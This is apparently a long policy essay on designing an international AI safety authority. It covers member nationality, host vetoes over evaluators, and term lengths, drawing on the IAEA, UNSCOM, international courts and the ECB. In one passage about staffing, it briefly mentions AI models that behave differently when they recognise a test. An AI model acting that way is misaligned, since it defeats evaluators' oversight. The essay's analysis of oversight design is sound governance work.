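A safety authority should count only one of a dual national's nationalities toward a nationality cap, but both when applying an exclusion rule. The Hamburg tribunal, which allows no more than one judge per state, uses the same test as the International Court of Justice to count a dual national under a single state, so that one person cannot use up two states' places. For recusal, the second nationality still creates a tie. The Addis Ababa guidelines therefore require members to declare all their nationalities, and exclude them from reviews, complaints and visits that concern any of those states. A safety authority might also have to count a nationality that a candidate gave up shortly before applying.

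A rule based only on nationality would miss many of the people most exposed to pressure from the host state. On the UN's panel on AI, a bar on American nationals would exclude two members but allow at least five others who work in the United States. A foreign researcher whose visa and laboratory depend on the host government may have more to lose by angering it than a citizen who has lived abroad for 20 years.

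Some international rules already cover such ties. When states in a law-of-the-sea dispute cannot agree on arbitrators, any appointed for them may not be nationals of the parties, work for them or ordinarily live in their territory, according to the treaty text published by the Philippine maritime institute IMOA. The Addis Ababa guidelines list residence, past employment and family relations among the possible sources of conflict. Members of the Hamburg tribunal may not have a financial interest in companies that exploit the sea or seabed, and may not decide a case in which they previously took part.

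Copying all these conditions would exclude many of the best evaluators where one country dominates the field, because many of them will have worked there at some point. A safety authority could instead bar current residents and employees of the host, as well as people who had recently worked for its government. Former employees of its companies could serve after a waiting period but would step aside from decisions about models or tests they had helped to build. The project should settle these questions when it appoints members, because if members argued about one another's ties after a worrying test result, a majority could use the rule to remove someone who disagreed with it.

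### Lost experts and a reluctant host

Excluding host nationals removes the most expertise when the host is a leading AI state. Four of the twelve candidates in the earlier example came from the host, including the two with the highest scores. Without them, only eight candidates remain for nine seats, and only seven of those reach the pass mark of 70. Those seven average 83, compared with 88 for the best nine of all twelve.

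The benefit to weigh against this loss depends on how loyal the host's member would be to the host. If that member had a 60 percent chance of voting to stop a dangerous run instead of 70 percent, the authority's chance of stopping it would fall only from 90 to 89 percent. If the member always voted to continue, it would fall to 81 percent. Barring the host's best expert therefore makes sense mainly if the partners expect the host to control their vote. Even then, the expert could advise the members without voting.

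The host may also refuse to let foreigners alone decide what happens in its laboratory. Cambodia would accept a UN-backed court for the crimes of the Khmer Rouge only if most of the judges were Cambodian. The 2003 agreement required more than a simple majority for decisions, so the Cambodian judges could not convict anyone without at least one foreign vote. A safety authority could similarly let the host's national keep a seat and a vote, but allow a run to continue after a serious warning only if at least five of the other eight members agreed. With the same odds as before, the authority would then stop 94 percent of dangerous runs and 19 percent of safe ones, however the host's national voted.

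## Letting states refuse individuals in nuclear inspection

A government may let foreigners into a sensitive site but object to a particular person. Nuclear inspection has allowed such objections for more than 60 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It employs its own inspectors but can normally send one only to a country that has accepted that person.

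### How an inspector gets into a country

Like the UN Charter, the IAEA's Statute puts competence ahead of geographical spread in hiring and forbids staff to take instructions from governments. The 35-state Board of Governors approves officials as inspectors, but that approval alone does not entitle them to work in any country.

The Agency's head, the Director General, then proposes the inspector to a particular state. The IAEA's 1961 document *The Agency's Inspectors* required him to send the state the person's name, nationality, grade and certified qualifications, and gave the state 30 days to answer. Paragraph 85 of INFCIRC/153, the model agreement for countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept these steps almost unchanged. Paragraph 9 of the same agreement, in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the Agency to obtain the state's consent and lets the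 state object at any time afterwards. If the state objects, the Agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action", which the text does not define.

Under the 30-day deadline, a state could block an inspector by never answering, because silence did not count as acceptance. The IAEA addressed this in 1997 by adopting the Additional Protocol, a supplement that binds only the states that accept it. Under Article 11, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. Article 12 requires the state to issue a visa within a month of a request. Without this rule, a state could accept an inspector and then ignore the visa application. The Protocol still allows a state to refuse an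 inspector by objecting openly.

### Iran's withdrawals

Iran has used the power to refuse inspectors several times. In January 2007, weeks after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, it refused 38. The IAEA replied that it still had enough people to do the work. In 2010 Iran barred two more, whom it accused of false reporting.

On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, having recently done the same to another. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that they were among the Agency's most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment, the process that can produce fuel for a bomb. Iran had removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to it. Grossi conceded that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted this, but called it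 "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran had refused far more people in 2007, but the 2023 removals did more damage because of the expertise lost.

Iran's foreign ministry described the move as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Its complaint was therefore about the four governments, not the inspectors' conduct. Those governments replied in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023) that the withdrawal would undermine the Agency's work. Two months later, Grossi still called it a "very serious blow", VOA reported. The evidence of harm comes mainly from the Agency, and outsiders cannot tell what the excluded inspectors would have found.

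By 2026 the dispute was about whether anyone could inspect Iran's main sites. Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025, and another war began in February 2026. Iran had not let the Agency into the bombed sites since the first strikes, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). In a report, the Agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV's *Iran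 rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Defenders of the right to refuse individual inspectors argue that a state without it would be more likely to refuse all inspectors. Iran had the right and still closed its sites, but it did so after they were bombed, so its case is weak evidence of how a state behaves in calmer times.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

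Two later treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, kept the right to refuse individual inspectors but limited when a state can use it. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tried its rules in a real inspection.

| | IAEA model agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical weapons treaty | Test-ban treaty |
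|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 30 days | 3 months | 30 days | 30 days |
| Effect of silence | No acceptance | Acceptance | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| When a later objection takes effect | At once | At once | After 30 days | After 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | Allowed | Allowed | Not for that inspection | Not for that inspection |

The last row matters because the notice of an inspection names the inspectors. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state usually learns who is coming between a day and a week ahead and can still object. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars a state from seeking to remove anyone from the team once it has received notice. Other objections take effect only after 30 days, which also makes it harder for a state to remove someone just before an inspection it expects.

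Neither treaty requires a state to give reasons for refusing inspectors or limits how many it can refuse. They require only that the state accept enough inspectors for the work to go on. If it accepts too few, the Director-General refers the problem to an executive council of member states. The council may take weeks to agree, and some of its members may be allies of the refusing state.

Both treaties also restrict inspectors' nationality when one state accuses another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a violation can request a "challenge inspection", and nationals of the accuser and the accused are excluded from the inspection team. The test-ban treaty has the same rule for its teams of up to 40 people. The Federation of American Scientists' commentary *On-Site Inspections* explains that the rule should help keep inspections objective and avoid even the appearance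 of favouritism. The accuser may send an observer, but the inspected state has 12 hours to refuse that person.

A safety authority could adopt this rule more easily for its evaluators than for its nine members. If a partner state accused the host of hiding a dangerous result, the authority could send a team with no nationals from either state.

Governments can also end their own nationals' work as inspectors under the test-ban treaty. States nominate many of the inspectors, and the commentary notes that a state could remove one of its nominees simply by declaring that the person could no longer do the job. This would end the inspector's work everywhere, while a foreign government's objection only keeps an inspector out of one country. An AI project should let the authority decide whether to remove evaluators, because otherwise they could lose their jobs for displeasing the governments that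 nominated them.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had no right to refuse individual inspectors. In late 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors anyway, and UNSCOM withdrew most of its other staff until Iraq let the Americans return.

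UNSCOM needed specialists quickly, and governments already employed them, so it relied mainly on people whom governments lent and continued to pay. On 6 January 1999, Gellman reported in *UNSCOM colluded with US*, a Washington Post article reprinted by the Irish Times, that the inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on Iraq and that Secretary-General Kofi Annan considered the evidence convincing. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman rejected that description of Annan's views. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that his team had spied or helped others spy, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

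The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It passed the parts about weapons to Butler and his American deputy and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Officials argued that this was unavoidable because the same Iraqi services guarded both the weapons and the regime. But the information they kept could also help Washington choose targets, and press reports said it had done so for the December 1998 air strikes.

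A second set of reports, in March, was more serious. American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The Post reported that they had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Post also reported that UNSCOM had neither known of this operation nor benefited from it, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. A White House spokesman acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

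These reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, but they did not cause it to lose access, because Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix.

Blix's staffing plan, which the United Nations (2000) published in April, made most inspectors UN employees, whom the Charter bars from taking outside instructions. Experts paid by governments could work for UNMOVIC only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. UNMOVIC would also train a reserve of specialists and give them UN contracts when it needed them. Iraqi oil sales funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*, so it did not depend on governments to pay salaries.

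The change risked a loss of expertise. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and those who remained had to compete for the new posts. Blix expected to hire some of them to preserve UNSCOM's institutional memory, according to Arms Control Today's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*. UNMOVIC had more than two years to recruit before Iraq admitted its inspectors in November 2002. A new safety authority is likely to have far less time.

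The new contracts removed the most obvious grounds for accusing UNMOVIC's inspectors of intelligence work, but Saddam Hussein still made that accusation in January 2003. New contracts could not have prevented the 1996 operation, because the antennas were in the equipment. The chemical weapons treaty deals with this risk by keeping inspection equipment in the custody of the treaty organisation's staff and letting the inspected state check it on arrival. A safety authority should do the same with testing software lent by a national AI institute, because the software could secretly copy parts of the model or send results back to the institute.

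### What a refusal costs

The host of an AI laboratory would have good reason to want the right to refuse individual evaluators. An evaluator with access to a frontier model could steal it or pass its secrets to a rival government, and UNSCOM shows that a state can use an inspection body for spying. But the person a host most wants to exclude may be either a spy or the evaluator most likely to find a fault, and the partners cannot tell which if the host gives no reason.

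Suppose that three of the authority's nine members are outstanding evaluators, each with a 90 percent chance of recognising a real danger, and that the other six each have a 60 percent chance. The average is still 70 percent. Suppose also that anyone who replaces a refused expert has a 60 percent chance.

| Experts whom the host refuses | Chance that the authority stops a dangerous run |
|---|---|
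| None | 91% |
| One | 86% |
| Two | 80% |
| Three | 73% |

One well-aimed refusal causes a loss of about five percentage points, compared with nine from a single captive vote in the earlier example. The partners might reasonably accept that loss to bring the host into the project, but they should be much less willing to allow three refusals. If all nine states had one refusal each, they could exclude nine people, which might be most of the leading experts in a small field. Only the host has to admit these people to its territory, so it has the best claim to a right of refusal. The partners can raise their objections when they vote on appointments.

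A refusal would also have wider effects than in nuclear inspection. An inspector whom Iran rejects can still work in Japan or Brazil, but if the project trains its models at one site, a member whom the host rejects has nowhere else to serve, so the refusal amounts to a veto of the appointment. If the host could also withdraw its acceptance later, members would know that they might lose their seats for voting to stop a training run. The host should therefore be able to refuse a member only before that member takes office.

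### Limits for members and staff

A fixed number of refusals is the easiest limit to enforce, because nobody has to judge the host's motives. For technical staff, the project would have to count refusals by speciality. Suppose the authority employs 30 evaluators, six of whom are expert at detecting models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Two refusals would remove only 7 percent of the staff but could remove a third of these experts, the same share that Iran excluded from the core group of inspectors. The project might allow one refusal in each speciality and train enough people in each to manage without the person refused.

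Requiring reasons would have made Iran's withdrawal harder to justify, since its stated grievance was against governments. But a state can invent a reason, so someone must have the power to reject it. A small panel with security clearance could read the host's evidence in confidence and decide within a few days. The host might still be unwilling to reveal how it knows someone is a spy, so the project could let it use its fixed number of refusals without explanation and require it to convince the panel of any others.

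The host should have to accept or refuse an evaluator within 30 days, before the training run begins, and silence should count as acceptance. The Additional Protocol allows three months, which could outlast a training run. A host that accepted an evaluator would also have to provide a visa, a building pass and an account on the computing system. The test-ban treaty gives states 48 hours to issue a visa, or requires them to issue it when the team arrives. If the host accepted an evaluator but had not issued the pass after two days, the project could count that as one of the host's refusals.

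The host should lose the right to object to individuals when the run starts, rather than when a worrying result leads to an inquiry, because by then it may already suspect what the evaluators will find. The chemical weapons treaty's 30-day delay before an objection takes effect would not be enough, because an objection made in the first week of a run could take effect before the decisive test. If the host found real evidence of theft during a run, the authority could cut off the suspect's access to the model immediately. If the suspect was a member of staff, a reserve evaluator would replace them. A suspect who was a member of the authority could still read the test reports and vote until the panel had examined the evidence.

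The project could also keep a refused evaluator in place until an equally qualified replacement starts work. Under the IAEA's model agreement, an objection removes the inspector before the Agency finds someone else the state will accept, so the state gains from any delay. If the evaluator stayed instead, a host that kept rejecting replacements would only prolong the original evaluator's stay.

None of these limits would help if the host locked the evaluators out. The IAEA can report a state that does this, but it cannot switch off an enrichment plant. A joint AI project could make the evaluators' access a condition of training, so that the run paused automatically if the host excluded them for more than a day. The partners would still need a technical way to enforce the pause, such as the shared kill switches in Forethought's plan.

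## Term length, reappointment and staggered replacement

A host that can refuse members only before they take office cannot use that power to punish them for their votes. If the rules allow second terms, it could still punish them by opposing their reappointment. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the European Court of Human Rights, where states abolished second terms in 2010.

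### The same judges under two rules

The old treaty text, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1994), gave the judges six-year terms and allowed re-election. The Council of Europe's *Protocol No. 14* (2004) replaced this with a single nine-year term, which ended early for anyone who reached 70. The ban on re-election applied immediately, even to judges already on the court.

That detail lets researchers separate career incentives from selection effects. The political scientist Øyvind Stiansen studied how the sitting judges voted before and after the change. Their governments had already chosen them, and their upbringing and training stayed the same, but they could no longer win another term. Larsson and colleagues report that these judges then favoured the states that had nominated them less than before, so some of their earlier bias must have come from the hope of reappointment.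 Comparing judges appointed before 2010 with those appointed later would not separate the two effects, because a government that can no longer drop a judge may choose more carefully for loyalty, and because an expert panel began screening nominees that year.

Separate opinions, in which judges explain their own views alongside the court's judgment, also suggest that judges felt freer after the reform to annoy the governments that had nominated them. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges wrote more of these opinions after the reform, and that more of them criticised the judge's own state and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to describe a violation as part of a wider problem and to advise their governments on how to fix it. Opinions are weaker evidence than votes, since a judge can criticise a government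 in a case it was bound to lose.

Neither study shows that single terms make judges impartial. The reform left governments in charge of nominations, and former judges may still want jobs at home. Molbæk-Steensig also points out that a government can put pressure on its judge in cases against other states. It might do this, for example, if a ruling against a neighbour would cast doubt on a similar law of its own.

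The incentive could work differently in a joint AI project. A Strasbourg judge who wanted a second term had to please one government above all, the one that drew up the list of candidates. If all the participating states voted on renewals, members would need to please a majority of them. But several of those states might depend on the host for computing power and vote as it wished. Renewable terms would then give all nine members a reason to please the host.

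### The trilemma and the EU's secret votes

A government can punish a judge for a vote only if it knows how the judge voted and has some power over the judge's future. From this, the legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack derived what they call the judicial trilemma. A court can have at most two of the following: independent judges, judges who are accountable through reappointment, and published individual votes. Before 2010, the European Court of Human Rights had reappointment and published votes, which left its judges somewhat less independent. It then gave up reappointment. The EU's Court of Justice kept renewable six-year terms but issues a single judgment without revealing how each judge voted.

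Jennifer Hillman, an American whom the US government declined to reappoint to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2011, agreed in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (2017) that independence should come first but thought the scheme too simple. She argued that it matters to whom a judge is accountable, because a judge who answers equally to many states has less reason to favour any one of them. She also argued that a court can be transparent by publishing dissents without the dissenters' names. A judge who has served nine years may want a second term less than one who has served four and has only just mastered the job.

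Judges on the EU court vote in secret, but *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2026) found that governments still dropped judges for ideological reasons. An earlier draft (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) covers 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when a judge's term expired and the government could reappoint or replace the judge. Governments kept the judge 73 percent of the time. Hermansen and Naurin used party manifestos to measure the ideological distance between the government making the decision and the one that first appointed the judge.

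A change from a conservative to a social democratic prime minister, or the reverse, more than doubled the odds that a judge would be replaced. Doubling the odds raises the average judge's chance of replacement from 27 percent to about 43 percent. The same political distance did not predict mid-term resignations, which suggests that governments, not judges, were responsible for the pattern. The governments' views on economic policy mattered, but their views on how much power the EU should have made no clear difference.

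A good reputation within the court gave judges some protection against replacement. At the Court of Justice, where the president chooses who drafts each judgment, governments were more likely to keep judges who had drafted many important ones. Judges whose colleagues had elected them to lead a chamber also had about half the odds of being replaced, though that estimate is less certain. Hermansen and Naurin conclude that renewable terms threaten independence less than scholars usually assume, because governments rely partly on the court's own assessment of its judges. But judges then depend on their court's leaders for the assignments that help them keep their seats.

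These results narrow the trilemma but do not refute it. If a government replaces a judge because a rival party appointed that judge, the judge could not have prevented it by voting differently. Secrecy can therefore still weaken career incentives, but it does not reduce selection effects, and renewable terms give every new government another chance to choose a judge.

For a safety authority, single terms would deal with both problems while members are in office. They would also make it less risky to publish individual votes, although members looking for their next job might still worry about publication. The project could release the votes five years after each decision, when many of the members would have left and settled into other work. Researchers could then check whose judgement had been good.

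### Seven empty seats in Geneva

At the WTO, a dispute over one reappointment escalated until the whole Appellate Body closed. Its members served four-year terms, renewable once. For years the WTO had reappointed every member who wanted a second term, according to Hillman, but any member state could block a renewal. On 12 May 2016 the United States announced that it would block the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because of his part in decisions it disagreed with, according to Good Authority's *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization*.

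In opposing Seung Wha Chang's reappointment, Washington named four appeals. He had decided each with two other members, so it was holding him responsible for shared rulings. Unsigned joint rulings offer members little protection when a government is willing to blame anyone who took part. *AB members challenge US over reappointment of Seung Wha Chang* (Kanth, 2016) reports that the six other members warned in a letter that the decision put trust in their independence at risk.

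The United States then blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members as well, until too few were left to hear an appeal. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. All seven seats are now empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. It said it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating rights and obligations that were not in the WTO's agreements.

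Some other WTO members may share parts of this complaint. Hillman thought some were concerned about long rulings with too little reasoning, even if they disliked the American tactics. But an empty court also helps a state that loses a case, because the state can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on some of its tax credits to the body it was keeping empty.

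Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves until the Appellate Body works again. The partners in an AI project would find it harder to set up a substitute, because the host's police would still guard the data centre and the host might not recognise the new body's votes. The project's founding treaty therefore needs rules on vacancies.

### Keeping the authority working

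The simplest rule is that members stay in office until they are replaced, as the treaties of the Strasbourg court and the EU court provide. The WTO had a weaker practice, under which members whose terms had expired finished the appeals they had started. The United States objected even to this in the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body*, complaining that one former member was still hearing an appeal eight months after leaving and another was working on five. It argued that the member states set the length of terms. A clause in the authority's founding treaty would leave less room for this objection, because every state would have accepted the clause on joining.

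Letting members stay past the end of their terms prevents a government from emptying the body by blocking successors, but it also lets the government keep a member it likes. That member then has a new reason to please the government, which could end the deadlock at any time. The project could prevent this by limiting the extra time to six months, then drawing a successor by lot from candidates who had already passed the screening panel and whose appointment would respect the nationality rules. At the International Court of Justice, the sitting judges fill the seat as a last resort. Drawing lots would be better for a small authority, because a majority of its members could otherwise keep choosing people who agreed with them.

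The voting threshold also needs to work when seats are vacant. The next table compares a fixed requirement of five votes with a majority of the members in office. As before, it assumes that each member has a 70 percent chance of voting to stop a dangerous run and a 30 percent chance of voting to stop a safe one.

| Members in office | Dangerous run stopped, five votes needed | Dangerous run stopped, majority needed | Safe run stopped, majority needed |
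|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 7 | 65% | 87% | 13% |
| 5 | 17% | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 0% | 78% | 22% |

With a majority rule, the authority loses only a few points when two seats are empty. But a body of three would be easy to capture, since two loyal members could decide everything. The treaty could forbid new training runs whenever fewer than five members were in office. A government that wanted no interruptions would then gain nothing by emptying seats. But vacancies would help a government that wanted delay, so this rule should be combined with the draw by lot.

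### Three members every three years

Staggered terms limit how quickly a group of states can take over the authority through ordinary appointments. Suppose the nine members serve single nine-year terms and the project replaces three of them every three years. A new coalition of states that gains enough votes to decide every appointment would name three members in its first round and reach a majority of six in its second. This would take three years if the coalition gained those votes just before a round, and nearly six if it gained them just after one.

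The next table compares this with other arrangements. The average assumes that a coalition is equally likely to gain control at any point between rounds.

| Arrangement | Time until the coalition has named a majority | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-year terms, all ending together | 0 to 9 years | 4.5 years |
| Nine-year terms, three ending every three years | 3 to 6 years | 4.5 years |
| Nine-year terms, one ending every year | 4 to 5 years | 4.5 years |
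| Six-year terms, three ending every two years | 2 to 4 years | 3 years |
| Three-year terms, all ending together | 0 to 3 years | 1.5 years |

Staggering rules out the extreme cases, in which a coalition replaces everyone within weeks or has no influence for most of a decade. It does not lengthen the average wait, which depends only on the length of the terms. It also limits how many members a short-lived coalition can name. A coalition that lasts four years has a 44 percent chance of naming all nine members if their nine-year terms end together. If three seats change every three years, it has a 33 percent chance of naming six members and otherwise names three.

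The UN's panel on AI resembles the last row of the table because its 40 terms all end on the same day. The Secretary-General in office then could propose 40 new people. For a panel that writes an annual report, the main drawback would be a slow start. A safety authority that replaced all its members at once might have nobody who remembered why an earlier test had misled everyone, and a government could time a risky training run to begin in the new members' first weeks.

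Resignations can give a coalition a majority sooner than staggered terms are meant to allow. At the EU court, 37 percent of appointments ended with the judge resigning before the term was over, according to the 2023 draft by Hermansen and Naurin. If two members of the authority resigned soon after a coalition had named three, the coalition could fill those seats too and gain its majority immediately. Having each replacement serve only the rest of the original term would keep the appointment rounds three years apart, but it would not prevent this. The project could choose a reserve member along with each member, so that the states in control when the member was appointed would also have chosen the successor.

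Of the first nine members, three should serve three years, three should serve six and three should serve nine. States would compete for the longest terms, so the project should assign terms by lot after the appointments. It could compensate the three members with the shortest terms by giving them extra pay after they leave. Letting them stand again would be riskier, because they would be hoping for reappointment during the authority's first training runs, when its practices were still forming.

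Each round of replacements should also preserve the balance of interests. If the members came from three groups of states with different stakes in the project, each round could replace one member from each group. Otherwise a single round might remove all three members from the states most likely to want a run stopped.

### What long single terms cost

A nine-year term that began in December 2017 would end in December 2026. OpenAI published its first GPT model six months into that period, so a member chosen for their expertise in 2017 would have had to learn most of today's field while in office. Staggered replacement regularly brings in members with newer knowledge. With nine-year terms and three replacements every three years, the members' average time since appointment varies between three and six years, compared with two to four years for six-year terms and replacements every two years.

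These figures match the coalition's waiting times because both depend on how fast the membership changes. Faster turnover brings in fresher expertise, but it also means a new majority of states can take over sooner. Six-year terms seem a reasonable compromise for AI, provided members also spend part of each year running evaluations themselves. A member who only reads reports could fall behind within two years under any system.

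Larsson and colleagues suggest three other possible drawbacks of single terms. A court may lose experienced judges just when they are most useful, its permanent staff may gain influence over newcomers, and good candidates may be unwilling to give up a career for one term. They know of no studies that test these ideas. Staff influence could matter a great deal in a safety authority, because its staff evaluators decide which tests to run and how to present the results.

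Members who cannot be reappointed may also work less hard. When EU judges seek another term, the EU's screening panel reviews them using measures of how promptly they handle their cases. Judges appear to have worked harder in response. The panel has never opposed a reappointment, so being measured may have been enough to motivate them. A safety authority could publish members' attendance and how long they took on each decision without making their jobs depend on the figures.

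### Removing a poor member

A member who turns out to be poor at the job could stay for years. The usual grounds for removal, misconduct and illness, do not cover someone who is honest and healthy but does not understand the evidence.

One incompetent member can do less damage than slight pressure on every member. Suppose eight members have the usual 70 percent chance of recognising a danger and the ninth guesses. The authority then stops a dangerous run 87 percent of the time instead of 90, and a safe one 13 percent of the time instead of 10. Suppose instead that the project makes terms renewable so that it can drop poor performers, and the wish to please the host lowers every member's chance of voting to stop a dangerous run from 70 to 65 percent. The authority then stops only 83 percent of dangerous runs.

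The project still needs a way to remove members for corruption, leaking secrets or refusing to do the work. Most courts leave this to the other judges, who may hesitate to act against a colleague. Some divide the task, such as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, where an international body can bring a complaint, the judges or a special tribunal review it, and the member states make the final decision. Giving states the final decision would be risky in a joint AI project, because those that want a run to continue might have the votes to remove a member who opposed it.

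A better division would let any participating state bring a complaint but give the fact-finding to an outside panel of judges and engineers. Removal could require the votes of six of the other eight members. The panel should not treat even a seriously mistaken vote as misconduct, because members would otherwise vote for whatever seemed easiest to defend. Removal for poor attendance or neglect should wait until any current training run has ended. In urgent cases, such as a member caught selling secrets, the panel could suspend the member and call in the reserve.

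### Jobs after the authority

Members limited to a single term cannot seek reappointment, but their home government's support may still decide whether they get their next job. This is less of a problem for courts, because many judges are close to retirement. Judges leaving the EU court were 65 on average, and few took demanding jobs afterwards. An AI specialist might join the authority at 38 and leave at 44, with more than 20 years of work ahead. Evidence from courts therefore probably understates how much later employment would matter to the authority's members.

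The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former members may not work for anyone with a strong interest in their decisions. For a safety authority, that would include the developers, their main investors and suppliers, and the participating governments. A two-year period would make it harder for a company to reward a particular vote, because the company would have to keep an unwritten promise long after the run had finished. It would not stop a member from trying to seem generally friendly to the industry.

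A ban this wide would leave many former members with little work except teaching, so the project would have to pay them while it lasts. With nine-year terms and three departures every three years, a two-year ban would mean paying two former members at any time on average, which adds 22 percent to the cost of nine salaries. Shorter terms cost more because members leave faster, adding 33 percent with six-year terms and 67 percent with three-year terms. These sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

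Members who come from a national AI institute are a harder case, because many will want their old jobs back. If their government can decide later whether to rehire them, it keeps much of the influence that a single term was meant to remove. The project could require each government to guarantee, before the appointment, that the member will have a post of the same rank after the cooling-off period. The government could still give a returning member dull work at that rank, so the project should also let members stay on as paid researchers if they do not want to go home.

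## National governors and the Executive Board at the European Central Bank

A member on loan from a national AI institute depends on their home government for a job to return to. At the European Central Bank (ECB), most of the people who set interest rates never leave their national institutions. The ECB's main decision-making body, the Governing Council, consists of the central bank governors of the 21 euro countries and the six members of the Executive Board, who run the ECB from day to day. Each country chooses its own governor, while the leaders of the euro countries choose the Board together. A safety authority could similarly combine the heads of national AI institutes with a few full-time members whom all the partners choose together.

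The *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) gives the two groups different terms and protections.

| | National governors | Executive Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 21 | 6 |
| Who chooses them | Their own state | Leaders of the euro states, jointly |
| Term | At least five years | Eight years |
| Second term | If national law allows | No |
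| Votes on interest rates | 15, in rotation | 6, permanent |
| Who can remove them | National authorities, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | The Court of Justice, if the Council or the Board asks |

### Fifteen votes for 21 governors

Every member had a permanent vote until 2015, when Lithuania became the 19th country to adopt the euro. Governors then began to take turns voting, under a system that the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014) compares to the one at the US Federal Reserve. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) describes the system since Bulgaria joined in January 2026. The governors from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands share four votes, so each can vote 80 percent of the time. The other 16 share 11, so each can vote about 69 percent of the time. Six governors have no vote in any given month, but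 they still attend, receive all the papers and speak.

Countries are ranked mainly by the size of their economies, with a smaller weight for the size of their banking sectors. If a 22nd country adopted the euro, the governors would split into three groups. Those from the five highest-ranked countries would still vote 80 percent of the time, the next 11 would vote 73 percent of the time and the last six would vote half the time. Rotation also protects the influence of the Board, whose six members hold 29 percent of the votes but would hold 22 percent if all 21 governors voted at once.

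Decisions about the ECB's own capital and profits follow a different rule. Governors' votes are weighted by their central banks' shares in the ECB's capital, and Board members' votes have no weight. An AI project could similarly weight votes by contribution when setting its budget, but not when deciding whether to stop a run.

Rotation would work badly for a safety authority. A governor who misses one interest-rate vote will soon have another, so the disadvantage evens out, but a vote to stop a run may come only once. The host could also schedule the riskiest stage for a month when the strictest member had no vote.

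### The governor of Latvia's central bank

A government that cannot give orders to its central bank governor might still try to remove the governor. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, its central bank governor, from doing his job while it investigated him for bribery. He and the ECB challenged the ban at the EU's Court of Justice. Challenges to national measures normally start in a national court, as Smits explains in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, but the ECB's statute lets a governor or the Governing Council go straight to the EU court.

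The court held that even a temporary ban counted as removal from office, because a government could otherwise avoid the rules on dismissal by suspending a governor indefinitely. It accepted that a state might need to suspend a governor during an investigation, for instance to prevent obstruction, but required sufficient indications of serious misconduct. Latvia supplied no such evidence, even after the court's president asked for documents at the hearing. The court annulled the ban on 26 February 2019 but did not interfere with the criminal investigation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019). Costa (2019) noted that the court had never before annulled a national act.

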